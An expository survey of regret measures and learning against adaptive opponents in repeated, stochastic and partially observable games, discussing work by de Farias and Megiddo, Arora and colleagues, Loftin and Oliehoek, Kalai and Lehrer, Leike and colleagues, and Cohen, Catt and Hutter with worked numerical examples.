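De Farias and Megiddo (2003), in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, had already used long trials to choose among whole strategies, which they call experts. An expert can itself react to the opponent, as tit-for-tat does. Their Strategic Experts Algorithm works in phases:

1. In phase i, pick an expert at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise, pick the one with the highest average reward so far.
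2. Follow that expert for one round the first time, two rounds the second time, and so on.
3. Update its average with the rewards it actually earned, and start the next phase.

Standard algorithms of this kind also credit an expert with what it would have earned against the opponent's recorded moves, which makes defecting look good against tit-for-tat. The Strategic Experts Algorithm does not do this, and its phases eventually grow long enough to outlast any fixed delay in the opponent's reaction. If its two experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect", its long-run average payoff against tit-for-tat is at least 3.

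This guarantee requires the opponent to be flexible, meaning that the average reward from following an expert must settle at the same value whatever happened before, and at a certain minimum speed. De Farias and Megiddo show why with a game in which the player wins by choosing the opposite side of a coin from the opponent. The opponent picks a secret sequence of, say, 20 heads and tails, and plays at random for 20 rounds. If the player's choices matched the secret sequence, the opponent plays tails forever, and the player can win every round. Otherwise the opponent plays at random forever. One of the experts may play the secret sequence, but an algorithm that doesn't know which expert that is has only one chance to follow it.

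Flexibility therefore again requires that mistakes can be undone. It allows more opponents than a fixed memory bound does, including some whose memory of old rounds only fades. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average and gives no rate, so it doesn't bound the learner's losses along the way.

### When low external regret does harm

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that a learner sometimes cannot keep both policy regret and external regret low, even though policy regret looks like the stricter measure.

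The payoffs match those of a trader who offers either sound or faulty goods each day. An inspector reports each evening whether that day's goods were sound, and customers buy only if the goods were sound on both of the previous two days. When they buy, the trader earns 1/2 for sound goods and 1 for faulty goods. Otherwise the trader earns nothing.

A trader who always sells sound goods earns 49 over 100 days. If customers had still bought as they did in response to that honesty, selling faulty goods every day would have earned 98, so the trader's external regret is 49. A trader who sells faulty goods every third day earns 33 and has no external regret, because customers were willing to buy only on the days when the trader cheated. This trader's policy regret, which accounts for how customers would have reacted to consistent honesty, is 49 − 33 = 16.

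No other pattern avoids the conflict. Let A be the number of days on which the trader sells sound goods to willing customers, and B the number on which it sells them faulty ones. The trader earns A/2 + B, while "always faulty" would have earned A + B on the same record. The difference is A/2, so external regret is low only if A is low. B can't exceed a third of the days, because two sound days must come before each faulty sale. The trader then earns at most about T/3, compared with T/2 for constant honesty, so its policy regret is at least about T/6. The proof in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* puts policy regret at T/2 because it omits the pattern of cheating every third day, but the regret is linear in T either way.

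Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that opponents who pursue their own interests cause less trouble than this. They prove that when two players both use stable algorithms with low external regret, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few actions barely changes what it does next. EXP3 is stable, and so is multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of successful actions in small steps. Over T rounds, changing the opponent's last m actions before each round alters these algorithms' choices by a total of order m√T, so external and policy regret can differ by only about that much.

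The theorem relies on a modified definition of policy regret, whose comparator replaces only the learner's last m actions and keeps the earlier ones. This is equivalent to the original definition if the opponent has a memory bound of m, but stable algorithms learn from the whole past. A reviewer of *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* objected that the modified comparator doesn't represent a fixed policy.

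The objection matters in games where a partner learns slowly but thoroughly. In the following game, each cell lists the learner's reward first and the partner's second.

| | Partner plays left | Partner plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Learner plays down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Playing up earns the learner 1 more whatever the partner does, so a learner with low external regret plays up almost always. A partner using multiplicative weights then learns to play left, and each gets 1 per round. If the learner had always played down, the partner would have learned to play right, and the learner would have received 2 in nearly every round. Playing down only in the last few rounds wouldn't have changed the partner's play and would have earned the learner 0 in those rounds. The learner therefore has almost no regret by the modified definition, but about 1 per round by the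 original one.

### Comparing with strategies that respond

Both versions of policy regret compare the learner with a single repeated action, which leaves out any strategy that responds to the other player. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes Repeated Policy Regret (RP-Regret), whose comparator can react to the history and change its policy over time.

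Let π be the learner's sequence of policies, one per round, and ω the other players' sequence. Let U(π, ω) be the learner's expected total reward when everyone follows these policies from the start. RP-Regret is the largest value, over all allowed alternatives π′, of

U(π′, ω) − U(π, ω).

External regret keeps the other players' actions the same. RP-Regret keeps their policies the same, so their actions can change.

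Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with the same prisoner's dilemma, dividing all payoffs by five. Two players who both use tit-for-tat cooperate throughout and each get 0.6 per round. Each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting against a cooperator would have earned 1. If both players keep their external regret sublinear, they must defect in almost every round, which gives each of them 0.2 per round.

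The RP-Regret of a tit-for-tat player never exceeds 0.4 in total, however long the game lasts. In the original payoffs, a defection against tit-for-tat gains at most 2 immediately and loses at least 3 in the next round, when the opponent retaliates. A defection goes unpunished only in the final round, so the best comparator cooperates until then and defects once, for a gain of 2, or 0.4 after dividing by five.

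### What RP-Regret requires

This comparator is so capable that no learner can keep RP-Regret sublinear without restrictions. Liu and colleagues prove that three are necessary in the worst case:

- The comparator must change its policy slowly. Suppose the learner guesses which side of a coin an opponent will show, and the opponent always shows the side that the learner is less likely to guess. The learner is wrong at least half the time. A comparator free to change in every round could be right every time.
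- The comparator must not have perfect recall. If it did, it could use the length of the history as a clock and follow a fixed rule such as "guess heads in round 17", with the same result.
- The opponent must not have perfect recall, because it could punish the learner's first action forever.

An opponent with a short memory can still punish the learner permanently. In Liu and colleagues' proof, the opponent has two special opening moves. In round 2, it copies the learner's first action if it opened with one of them and does the opposite if it opened with the other. From then on it repeats its own previous action. It chooses the opening that makes permanent defection more likely, given the learner's policy. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting against a cooperator earns 4, the learner averages at most 2.5 per round, while a comparator that makes the right first move gets at least 3. The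 opponent looks back only one round, but repeating its own last action carries the effect of the learner's first move into every later round. Arora and colleagues' memory bound excludes this case because it limits how long the learner's actions can affect rewards, not just how far back the opponent looks.

Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of the past to fade exponentially. If two histories share the same last L rounds, the probabilities a policy gives an action after each history may differ by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. The condition also applies when L is zero, so it limits the effect of the most recent round too.

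This is a severe restriction. Two of the paper's three algorithms have guarantees that require γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. With two actions, the history can then change the opponent's probability of cooperating by at most about 7 percentage points. Tit-for-tat changes it from 0 to 1, which violates the condition for every γ. So these guarantees don't cover tit-for-tat, the strategy that motivates the measure, even though a learner can easily do well against it. The necessity results don't contradict this, because they are about the worst opponents in a class.

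### Three algorithms and a test

Minimizing RP-Regret is computationally hard because the probability of a history is a product of policies from many rounds. This makes the problem nonconvex, so a method that makes small improvements can stop short of the best solution. Liu and colleagues propose three ways to avoid this difficulty.

One algorithm assumes an oracle, a routine that solves such problems. It restarts regularly and adds random noise to its choices. Apart from errors due to the oracle and to ignoring distant rounds, its regret grows like T^0.8·P^0.2, where P is an upper bound on the comparator's total change.

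Another approach minimizes a local version of the regret measure, which changes the learner's policy in one round at a time and adds up the gains. Simple gradient steps work on this version, but it can miss improvements that require changing several rounds together. The bound also quadruples with each extra round of memory in a game with two players and two actions each.

The remaining algorithm treats the last M rounds as the state of a stochastic game and optimizes how often each combination of state and actions occurs. It requires the opponents to change their policies slowly and to choose every action with some minimum probability. Tit-for-tat with occasional random errors meets both conditions. To bring average regret below ε, the algorithm needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes about 16 times as many rounds if the total change in policies stays the same.

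RP-Regret also has a limitation that these algorithms share. It holds the opponents' sequence of policies fixed, including any changes over time. If an opponent changed its policy because of how the learner treated it, the change is treated as if it would have happened anyway. Such learning could be written as a single policy that depends on the whole history, but the requirement of fading influence rules out permanent changes, such as a novice that improves for good after ten consultations.

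Liu and colleagues tested the local algorithm on the Stag Hunt. Two hunters each get 1 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter gets 0.8. In a single round, hunting stag is better only if the other player hunts stag with probability above two thirds, so cautious players can easily settle for hare.

Both players used the algorithm, with memories of one, two or three rounds. Liu and colleagues report that the algorithm led to joint stag hunting more often in 10,000 runs of 100,000 steps each, starting from random policies. This supports the idea that players can do better by considering each other's responses. But because both players used the same method, the experiment doesn't show how the algorithm would fare against an unfamiliar opponent. The regret guarantee also doesn't predict which of the two equilibria the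 players will reach.

### When the world changes too

In a repeated game, only the players' behaviour changes from round to round. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to two-player stochastic games, in which the players also see and affect a changing state. The game resets after each episode of H steps. The opponent chooses its policy for an episode after seeing the learner's, as citizens might respond to a newly announced tax. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) extends policy regret to games with hidden states.

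An opponent that remembers all the learner's past policies can again force linear regret. Even if the opponent ignores the learner and switches arbitrarily among a small set of policies, the number of episodes needed to learn good play can grow exponentially with H.

Suppose instead that the opponent follows a fixed rule and responds only to the learner's current policy. The learner could treat each of its policies as an arm of a bandit, but there are too many. With two actions, five states and four steps, it has 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that the learner may have to try a large share of them, because the opponent may respond completely differently to two almost identical policies.

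They therefore assume that the opponent is consistent, meaning that its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's policy does there. In the example, the learner then has to learn only 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 responses instead of a million. Their algorithm is optimistic about both the environment and the opponent's responses, and its policy regret grows like √T. This is better than the T^(2/3) of block play because the opponent's rule never changes. For opponents with longer memories, another algorithm repeats each policy until the old ones have dropped out of the opponent's memory, and only then collects data. Its policy regret also grows like √T, but with much larger constants. Both algorithms must still search an exponentially large set of policies, so they reduce the amount of experience needed but not the computation.

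Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that self-interested opponents would naturally be consistent, but that seems doubtful when actions have later consequences. A rational firm deciding whether to enter a market today may change its decision if the incumbent changes only its pricing plan for tomorrow, and consistency forbids this. The algorithms tolerate small departures from consistency, but with an additional loss proportional to T.

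### Treating the opponent as part of the state

A sceptic could reply that this doesn't require a new kind of regret. Regret in an MDP already accounts for how another policy would have changed the state, so the learner could treat the opponent's memory as part of the state.

This works for tit-for-tat. The state is the learner's previous action, and its current action becomes the next state. Cooperating earns 3 after a cooperation and 0 after a defection, while defecting earns 5 and 1, respectively. The best long-run policy is to always cooperate. A learner that always defects has a regret of about 2 per round in this MDP, which matches its policy regret. The guarantee for UCRL2 applies because the learner can get from either state to the other in one round.

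The same construction works for any fixed rule that depends on the last k rounds. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) models such a game as an MDP whose states are the last k pairs of actions. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that the learner can do as well using only this state as with any strategy that uses the entire history of the game.

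MDP regret can even be the better measure, because its comparator can act differently in different states. The farmer who harvests every year has regret in the MDP but no policy regret in Arora and colleagues' original sense, because the better policy, resting the soil only when it is tired, isn't a constant action.

The drawback is the number of states. With two players and two actions each, there are 4^k possible histories of k rounds, which is 1,024 for five rounds and about a million for ten. With ten-round histories, if the learner could get from any state to any other within ten rounds, UCRL2's bound of D·S·√(A·T) would fall below T only after about 220 trillion rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the learner knew that the opponent reacts only to the learner's own actions, ten rounds would give 1,024 states, and the bound would fall below T after about 210 million rounds.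 The bound for block play grows only linearly with memory length, but it covers only regret against constant actions.

The learner must also be able to start over. An opponent that reacts forever to the learner's first action creates an MDP with two groups of states, one for each kind of first action. The learner can't move between the groups, so the diameter is infinite. A learner also usually can't reset a real partner's memory between episodes.

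A partner that is itself learning creates a different problem. The partner using multiplicative weights follows a fixed rule, and its state is how many times the learner has played up and how many times it has played down. One of these counts rises every round, so no state occurs twice. The MDP describes the partner correctly, but the learner can't estimate anything by returning to a state. It can learn only by assuming that the partner will behave similarly in similar states.

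## Can any learner avoid regret against a partner that keeps adapting?

No learner can guarantee low regret against every partner, even if all the partners forgive mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove this for repeated games in which the learner knows every payoff and is uncertain only about the partner's strategy. Single-learner theory assumes that a learner can undo its mistakes, but with an adaptive partner, how long that takes also matters.

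### One wrong move

In Loftin and Oliehoek's first example, Alice has two actions and her partner Bob has three. The table shows Alice's reward.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right | Bob plays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob follows one of two grim-trigger strategies, and Alice doesn't know which. In the first, he plays left for as long as Alice does, but plays safe forever once she has played right. The second is the same with left and right swapped. If Alice's first move matches Bob's, she can get 2 in every round. If it doesn't, she gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round. She learns which strategy Bob is using only after her first move, when it is too late to undo a wrong choice.

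Suppose Alice's first move is left with probability p. Her long-run average is at most 1 + p with the first Bob and 2 − p with the second. These bounds add up to 3, so she can guarantee at most 1.5, which she does by tossing a fair coin to choose her first move.

Loftin and Oliehoek evaluate Alice by adaptive regret, a version of policy regret that uses long-run averages. It is the highest expected average reward that any expert on a given list would have earned with the same Bob, minus Alice's own. A finite number of bad rounds therefore doesn't increase it unless those rounds permanently change Bob's behavior. In the example, Alice's adaptive regret is at least 0.5 with one of the two Bobs. Liu and colleagues note that their RP-Regret is the same as adaptive regret when no player's memory is restricted.

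Few cooperative partners would punish a learner forever, though one might switch to a safe action after an early bad outcome. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore next consider partners that always forgive.

### Forgiveness without a deadline

The Strategic Experts Algorithm of de Farias and Megiddo avoids adaptive regret if the partner is flexible. A partner is flexible if each expert e has a value μₑ such that, after any history, following e for s rounds gives an average reward that differs from μₑ by at most c/sʳ in expectation. The constants c and r, with r above 1/4, must be the same for every history, so a trial of a given length is as informative in round 10,000 as in round 10.

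Fictitious play, a learning rule from the 1950s, violates this condition. A player who uses it counts how often the other player has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Suppose Bob uses it in the game above and receives the same rewards as Alice. Alice plays left for 100 rounds, then switches to right. Bob keeps playing left until right is the more common action in his count, which takes more than 100 rounds, and Alice gets nothing in the meantime. If she had played left 10,000 times, she would have to wait more than 10,000 rounds.

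The long-run value of playing right is 2. For Alice's average during the trial to reach even 1.9, the trial must last about 20 times as long as all the play before it.

Fictitious play satisfies a weaker condition, called open-endedness, in fully cooperative games like this one. A partner is open-ended if committing to an expert forever gives the same long-run average payoff after any history, however long the partner takes to adapt. Alice can recover from any mistake with such a partner, but the time she needs may keep growing.

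That alone doesn't make a partner hard to play with. Against fictitious play in this game, Alice can pick either action, stay with it and get 2 per round in the long run. She has difficulty when she doesn't know which action will be rewarded and must find out by trial.

### The impossibility theorem

In the game used for the theorem, Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions, and Alice gets 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. The experts are the N fixed actions. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that for any N of at least 3, any learning algorithm and any small δ above zero, there is an open-ended Bob with whom Alice's adaptive regret is at least

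½ × ((N − 2)/N − δ)².

For N = 10, the bound approaches ½ × 0.8² = 0.32 as δ goes to zero, so Alice's long-run average reward falls short of the best fixed action's by about a third of the reward range. The bound approaches one half as N grows.

The proof constructs Bob's strategy from Alice's algorithm. Suppose first that there are ten actions and that her algorithm always eventually settles on one. Bob begins by choosing at random, so each of her actions earns an average reward of 0.1 and she learns nothing. Because he knows her algorithm, he can find a round by which she will almost certainly have settled, and an action on which she settles with probability at most 0.1. After that round, he plays this action whenever she played it in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random. Repeating that action would now earn her 1 per round, but she has probably settled on another that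 earns 0.1 on average. Her expected average reward is at most about 0.2, so her regret is at least about 0.8.

If she never stops exploring, Bob can exploit her switching. Each time she switches to a new action, he works out how long she is likely to stay with it and plays at random for at least that long. If she stays longer, he matches her until she leaves, so any action would eventually give her a payoff of 1 in every round if she stuck to it. She almost never stays long enough, because Bob can make the chance that she ever does as small as he likes by waiting longer each time. She averages about 0.1, so her regret is about 0.9. The Strategic Experts Algorithm fails here even though its trials keep getting longer, because Bob's waiting times grow faster.

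Whether an algorithm ever settles can also be random. If Alice keeps exploring forever with probability γ, the first kind of Bob causes regret of at least about 0.8 − γ, and the second kind causes at least about 0.8γ. The larger of these bounds is smallest, at about 0.36, when γ is about 0.44. The theorem's bound of 0.32 is a simpler, slightly weaker version.

These Bobs are implausible partners, because each one has to know Alice's algorithm and spends much of the game choosing at random when matching her would serve a shared goal better. Since every learner has some Bob who defeats it, the theorem limits what Alice can guarantee, but it is little guide to how she would do with an ordinary colleague. If her algorithm might or might not settle, the Bob who defeats it may be impossible to compute. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could avoid adaptive regret against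 all computable open-ended partners. But most algorithms in the literature either always settle or never do, and each of those has a computable Bob who defeats it.

### What the ways out give up

One solution is to limit how long a partner takes to respond. Memory bounds and flexibility both do this, but they exclude partners who learn from the whole past. An algorithm by Jan Poland and Marcus Hutter allows the necessary trial length to grow, but more slowly than the fourth root of the number of rounds played. After 10,000 rounds, the fourth root is 10, while fictitious play can require a trial of more than 10,000 rounds.

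Loftin and Oliehoek define open-ended regret by comparing Alice's reward with what an expert could still guarantee after the worst possible history. This measure doesn't count permanent losses from early mistakes. In the grim-trigger game, for example, both fixed actions guarantee only 1 after the worst history, so Alice has no regret even if she guesses wrong. The theorem's lower bound still applies to open-ended regret. The Bobs in the proof are open-ended, so no history is worse than any other in the long run.

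Loftin and Oliehoek prefer to restrict Bob's reasons for adapting. They suggest assuming that he uses the simplest strategy among the best responses to his beliefs about Alice. If Bob is certain she will always play left, he would then never use a grim trigger, because "always play left" is simpler and gives him the same reward. If he thinks she is equally likely to always play left or always play right, adapting to her is rational. They also suggest limiting how many levels deep Bob reasons about Alice's reasoning. Either assumption might exclude the contrived partners and keep the sensible learners, but Loftin and Oliehoek give no algorithm with a regret guarantee under either one.

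*Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems* (2023) made some progress by constructing classes of learning agents that reliably cooperate with one another. It left open whether one agent could learn to cooperate with every partner that meets the paper's criteria for social intelligence.

### Does a prior over partners help?

A Bayesian learner can extend type-based reasoning to whole strategies, including learning rules, so the partner is free to keep changing.

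*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the classic result. In an infinitely repeated game, players know their own payoffs and play best responses to their beliefs about the others. If each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others really follow, the players learn to predict the course of play accurately and end up playing approximately as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

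The grain of truth, meaning the prior probability a learner gives to the truth, can be tiny. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cite a standard bound on total prediction error that is proportional to the logarithm of 1 divided by this probability. Lowering the probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the bound.

Accurate prediction doesn't prevent adaptive regret, though. In the grim-trigger game, a prior that gives each Bob probability one half includes the true Bob, but Alice still can't expect more than 1.5. Adaptive regret doesn't require bad luck either, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Suppose the game has the earlier payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 and 0 if only one defects) and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance that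 Bob will defect from the next round on, whatever she does, and a 10 percent chance that he will cooperate until she defects.

- If she defects now, she gets 5 and then 1 in every round, worth 5 + 9 = 14 in total.
- If she cooperates for as long as he does, she gets 30 if he is trustworthy and 11.1 if he isn't, or about 13 on average.

Cooperating now and defecting in the next round is worth only 12.4, so Alice defects at once. If Bob was trustworthy, she gets 1 per round instead of 3, an adaptive regret of 2. She had assigned the truth a prior probability of 10 percent, and both players defect forever, which is a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem holds, but it doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium. Alice never sees the evidence that would have shown her mistake.

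### A prior that contains the other learner

The grain of truth is also hard to guarantee when Bob is a Bayesian learner himself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case where it holds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever", including the one where t never comes. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also on the list. This is no longer true if the players add tit-for-tat. For example, a player might do best to defect and later try cooperating again, in case the partner forgives, and no strategy on the list does that.

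Extending the lists doesn't solve the problem, as Meulemans and colleagues explain. If Bob's list lacks Alice's best response, he can add it, but this changes his beliefs and therefore his own best response, which may now be missing from her list. When she adds it, her best response may change too. The players need a list that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that same list.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that for many games no such list can also meet some natural-looking conditions. A simple example is matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. An opponent who can predict a player's choices can win every round, so a player who is playing well must be unpredictable. Nachbar's theorem doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better within a single round.

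Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of predicting*, found simple games in which rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately. They add a small random amount to each payoff. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are exactly equally good, which they almost never are after this change. The players therefore choose predictably, and each would exploit the other if it had learned to predict.

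Leike and colleagues avoid these results by using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability above one half?", even about programs that consult the oracle themselves. A program could query the oracle about which of two outputs it is more likely to produce, and then produce the other. Any fixed answer would be false, but if the oracle answers at random with equal probabilities, both outputs have probability one half and neither answer is wrong. Leike and colleagues use this oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class.

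Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, report that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply a full proof. They also explain why Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the class. One of his conditions requires every randomizing strategy to have a deterministic stand-in on the list that takes only actions the original would take with some minimum probability. The class contains a randomizing strategy with no such stand-in. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because it needs arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, which the class doesn't allow.

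The solution is still far from a usable learner. A program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely but can't determine when an answer is close enough. All the players must also consult the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues say is hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative in which an agent also predicts its own actions. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own policy as separate from that environment. Their embedded agent has beliefs about whole universes that contain the agent itself, so its own choices can be evidence about what others will do. If two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each can reason that the other will probably choose as it does, and cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents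 whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent does the best it can according to its own beliefs. They also construct a universal predictor that can supply the grain of truth without a reflective oracle.

This approach raises doubts about the comparator used to measure regret. Suppose two copies of an agent always cooperate and get 3 each per round. Adaptive regret is calculated by changing one copy's strategy while holding the other's fixed. The comparator therefore defects against a constant cooperator and gets 5, so each copy has a regret of 2 per round. But if the copies can only change together, neither can defect while the other cooperates, and defecting would give each of them 1. The new guarantee is still weaker than low regret, because a strategy can be best according to mistaken beliefs yet perform poorly.

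### Exploring everything when harm is permanent

Kalai and Lehrer's players know the game. If players must also learn the game, even a grain of truth may not lead them to an equilibrium. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players of matching pennies don't know what game they are playing. The matching player repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads, so the matching player wins two thirds of the rounds and the other wins one third. Either could win every round by predicting the other. But each believes from the start that departing from its routine would very probably bring zero reward forever, so they never depart and never get evidence against this belief.

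Thompson sampling adds the missing exploration. The learner draws one possible world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then draws again. If all players do this over the class that Leike and colleagues constructed, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of a best response goes to 1. That best response is judged from the player's current situation, so the result doesn't count what the player lost earlier.

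That loss can be total. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment they eventually do as well as possible from their current position. Low regret is a stricter goal because it compares an agent with what was possible at the start. They prove that even the weaker goal is dangerous if the true environment offers no way to keep getting near-maximal rewards forever. For any event, such as the agent's destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to bring it about, at least on a regular basis.

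The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent has tried some plan only a finite number of times and will never try it again.
2. There is a computable environment that matches everything seen so far, but in which one more try would bring maximal rewards forever.
3. An agent that is optimal in the long run in every computable environment can't ignore this possibility, so it must try every plan infinitely often.
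4. If a plan causes the event with a probability of at least 1 percent each time, the chance of escaping it is below 1 percent after 500 tries, and it goes to zero.

The theorem applies to partners as well as to physical dangers. Steady cooperation with a grim-trigger partner in the prisoner's dilemma yields a reward of 3 out of a possible 5, so the player's rewards cannot stay near the maximum forever. A Thompson-sampling player that rules out no computable environment will therefore defect sooner or later and end the cooperation for good. Defecting is then its best policy, so the player still counts as asymptotically optimal.

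A Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward can stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable given the danger of exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second gives 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns probability one half to that round never coming. If it tries the second action in round 100 and gets 0, that probability rises to 102/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another trial is then worth at most 0.455 on a scale where the first action is worth 0.5, so the agent never tries again. If the second action starts giving 1 in round 150, as could happen when its reward depends on a peer that improves slowly, the agent loses half the available reward in each round from then on.

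Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. However, it is not guaranteed to match the best policy, and it is only as safe as the mentor's own behaviour. A mentor who only vetoed dangerous plans might fail to recognize some of them. Cohen and colleagues expect that a mentor who chooses the actions will often avoid such plans anyway, because they are too complicated and unfamiliar to attempt.

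## How much harder does hidden information make exploration?

Hidden information can raise the number of trials a learner needs from a handful to a million. Single-learner theory assumes that observations suffice to estimate values. When they don't, a learner can fail repeatedly without finding out what it did wrong. A learner also needs computing time to decide what to try. A problem that takes few trials can still require an infeasible amount of computation, and vice versa.

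### The combination lock

Suppose a safe has two buttons and opens if the learner presses the right sequence of 20. Its display stays blank until the last press, when the safe either opens and gives a reward of 1, or resets. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, and a failed attempt rules out only one. If all sequences are equally likely, a learner that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 attempts on average. No method does better, because every failure gives the same feedback. With four buttons, there would be over a trillion sequences.

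The lock is a small POMDP whose latent state is either "correct so far" or "already wrong", and the two look the same until the end. If a light came on after the first wrong press, the learner would know the other button was right at that point. It would then fail at most 20 times, and 10 times on average.

A comparator that knows the combination earns 1 in every episode, so the learner's regret rises by 1 per episode until it finds the combination. Regret is eventually sublinear because the search ends, but it will probably look linear for the first several hundred thousand episodes.

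This difficulty comes entirely from the number of samples the learner needs. Going through a list of sequences takes almost no computing time, and planning takes almost none once the learner knows the combination.

### An opponent can hide the state

A learner can face the same difficulty in a game whose state it sees in full. A doorkeeper could replace the safe, watching the learner press the buttons and opening a door only after 20 correct presses. The hidden part of the lock would then be in the doorkeeper's memory. The learner would see the door and everything the doorkeeper does, but the doorkeeper would do nothing until the end.

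Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) prove in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that an opponent following one fixed policy, with memory of the current episode, can reproduce any POMDP in a stochastic game of similar size. In a second construction, the opponent needs no memory. Before each episode, it secretly draws one of H policies that depend only on the current state and step, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The learner doesn't know which policy it is facing, so the draw is hidden information.

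How hard such a game is depends on the comparator used to measure regret. Suppose an opponent plays rock 500 times and then paper 500 times. A player who chooses at random among rock, paper and scissors breaks even on average. That is the equilibrium value, so the player has no regret against it. Always playing paper would have won 500 rounds and tied the rest, so the random player's regret against the best fixed action is 500.

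Liu, Wang and Jin use the stricter comparison, which measures the learner against the best fixed policy for the sequence of policies the opponent actually used. Their results also depend on whether the opponent reveals its policy after each episode. In the table, K is the number of episodes, and a memoryless policy depends only on the current state and step.

| What the learner sees of the opponent | Policies open to the comparator | Opponent | Regret |
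|---|---|---|---|
| Its actions | memoryless | one fixed policy with memory | can be linear until about 2^H episodes |
| Its actions | memoryless | random draws from H memoryless policies | can be linear until about 2^H episodes, but up to H times smaller |
| Its policy, after each episode | memoryless | any | grows like √K |
| Its policy, after each episode | any | few different policies | grows like √K |
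| Its policy, after each episode | any | up to 2^H different policies | can be linear until about 2^H episodes |

The last row comes from a guessing game in which only the final step counts. The learner scores 1 if its final action matches the opponent's, and the opponent chooses every action by tossing a coin. Over 1,000 episodes, no learner can expect more than 500 points. With 20 steps per episode, the opponent can play the first 19 in 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, ways, so the same opening rarely occurs twice. A policy chosen in hindsight can therefore use each opening to identify the episode and play the matching final action, scoring almost 1,000. The learner could not have played better, so its regret of about 500 reflects an unreasonable comparator rather than poor exploration.

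Seeing the opponent's policies reduces the number of episodes needed but not necessarily the computing time. Liu, Wang and Jin consider a learner that knows the rules of the game completely and an opponent that draws from a short, known list of memoryless policies and reveals each one after using it. They prove that even in this setting, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep regret sublinear at a reasonable rate unless efficient randomized algorithms exist for all NP problems, which computer scientists consider very unlikely.

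### When observations reveal enough

These lower bounds apply to worst cases, and in many games the observations reveal something about the hidden state. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (Liu, Szepesvári and Jin, 2022) identifies a large class of POSGs, called weakly revealing games, that agents can learn from a reasonable number of samples.

Suppose a strong peer answers correctly 90 percent of the time, a medium peer 70 percent and a weak peer 50 percent. One answer can't distinguish a medium peer from a peer that is equally likely to be strong or weak, because the chance of a correct answer is 70 percent in both cases. Two answers from the same peer can, because a medium peer gets both right with probability 0.49, while a peer that is equally likely to be strong or weak does so with probability (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53.

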